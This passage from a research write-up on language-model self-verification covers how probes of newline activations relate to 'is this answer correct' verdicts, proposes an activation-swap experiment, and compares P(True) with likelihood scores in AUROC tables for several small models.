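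Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of framings but different tasks, and only 0.37 when they came from different pairs of framings. The choice of framings could also reverse conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen models, results from one pair suggested that larger models represent being tested more clearly (a correlation of 0.94), while results from another suggested that they represent it less clearly (−0.82).

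A similarity of 0.37 is still far above chance for vectors of this size, so the directions partly overlap. But a researcher who uses only one wording cannot tell the shared part from the part specific to that wording. Noël notes that researchers build directions for truthfulness in the same way. The same problem could affect a probe at the newline, because the activations there reflect the words "Your answer:" earlier in the prompt.

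A later instruction can change a newline probe without changing any activation at the newline, because it changes the verdicts used as labels. If a model reversed every verdict when asked whether the answer was incorrect, a probe refitted to the new verdicts would have exactly the opposite weights, even though its input was identical. So a change in the probe's direction is not evidence that the model represents the answer differently.

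### One answer, three instructions

Suppose a prompt asks who wrote *Middlemarch* and answers Charles Dickens, when the author was George Eliot. The next line asks whether the answer is correct (No), whether it is incorrect (Yes), or whether it names a person (Yes). The model's state at the newline before that line is the same in each case. The three accounts differ in how the model gets from that state to its verdict.

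| Account | Is it correct? | Is it incorrect? | Does it name a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored verdict | Reads out the stored judgement | Reads out the same judgement with the words reversed | Needs other information about the answer |
| Partial preparation | Combines several cues, such as a match with the model's own candidate | Combines the cues again, perhaps with different weights | Uses the cue for the type of answer |
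| Fresh computation | Compares the answer with the question | Makes the comparison again | Examines the answer alone |

If the newline holds a single judgement s, and the later conversion into words is a simple linear one, the margins for the first two questions are

m₁ = a₁ + b₁s

m₂ = a₂ − b₂s

with b₁ and b₂ positive. Across many answers, the two margins would then give exactly opposite rankings. The verdicts themselves could still contradict each other, because the constants a₁ and a₂ can shift the cut-offs. Partial preparation and fresh computation allow the rankings to differ in other ways. An imperfect reversal would not refute a stored verdict, however, since Jang and colleagues found that negation disrupts the output even when the state before it still contains the evaluation.

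The third question is a useful control for decoding. A probe at the newline could probably predict the verdict on that question too, because names of people are easy to tell from names of places or dates, but few researchers would conclude from this that the model had already decided whether the answer named a person.

Researchers could separate the accounts more clearly by taking the newline state from a prompt that correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and inserting it into the *Middlemarch* prompt. If the state carries a general judgement that the answer is right, the first verdict should move towards Yes and the second towards No, while the third stays at Yes. If it carries the answer's type, the third should move towards No, because Canberra is not a person. If it carries only the answer's identity, there is no reason for the first verdict to move towards Yes, because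 Canberra did not write *Middlemarch*.

If the model judges its answer only after the instruction, the swap should not change any verdict while the answer tokens are intact. But a second copy of the judgment at the last answer token could also keep the verdicts the same, so researchers would need to repeat the swap with that token erased.

### What a one-token check adds in practice

Asking for a verdict takes an extra pass through the model, so it is worthwhile only if it adds information beyond the answer's likelihood. In the study that compared a plain verification prompt with an audit wording, Phalod also tested P(True) against two likelihood scores, the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Five models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows the AUROC for correctness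 with the plain verification prompt.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
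| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC, verification improves a lot on average likelihood for the two Qwen models and Phi-2, but average likelihood is a weak baseline that barely beats guessing. Total likelihood is much stronger, and on TruthfulQA it outperforms P(True) in every model. That comparison is not quite fair, because Phalod tested P(True) on answers selected by average likelihood, but tested total likelihood on answers selected by total likelihood. TinyLlama's P(True) on TruthfulQA is worse than guessing, so it tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

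The practical gain depends on how many answers a user can keep at an acceptable error rate. If no more than 10% of the answers Qwen 2.5 7B gives on ARC can be wrong, it can answer only 0.9% of the questions using the average likelihood, 33.4% using the total likelihood, and 46.3% using P(True). On TruthfulQA, even with a 20% error limit, it can answer only 0.9% of the questions using P(True), but 35.1% using the total likelihood.

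As with the audit wording, these output scores cannot show whether the model reads out a stored judgement or makes a new evaluation. The poor results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B should also be interpreted cautiously. The model answered only 27.8% of the ARC questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options. It was trained to reason in writing, but here it had to judge each answer in a single token.
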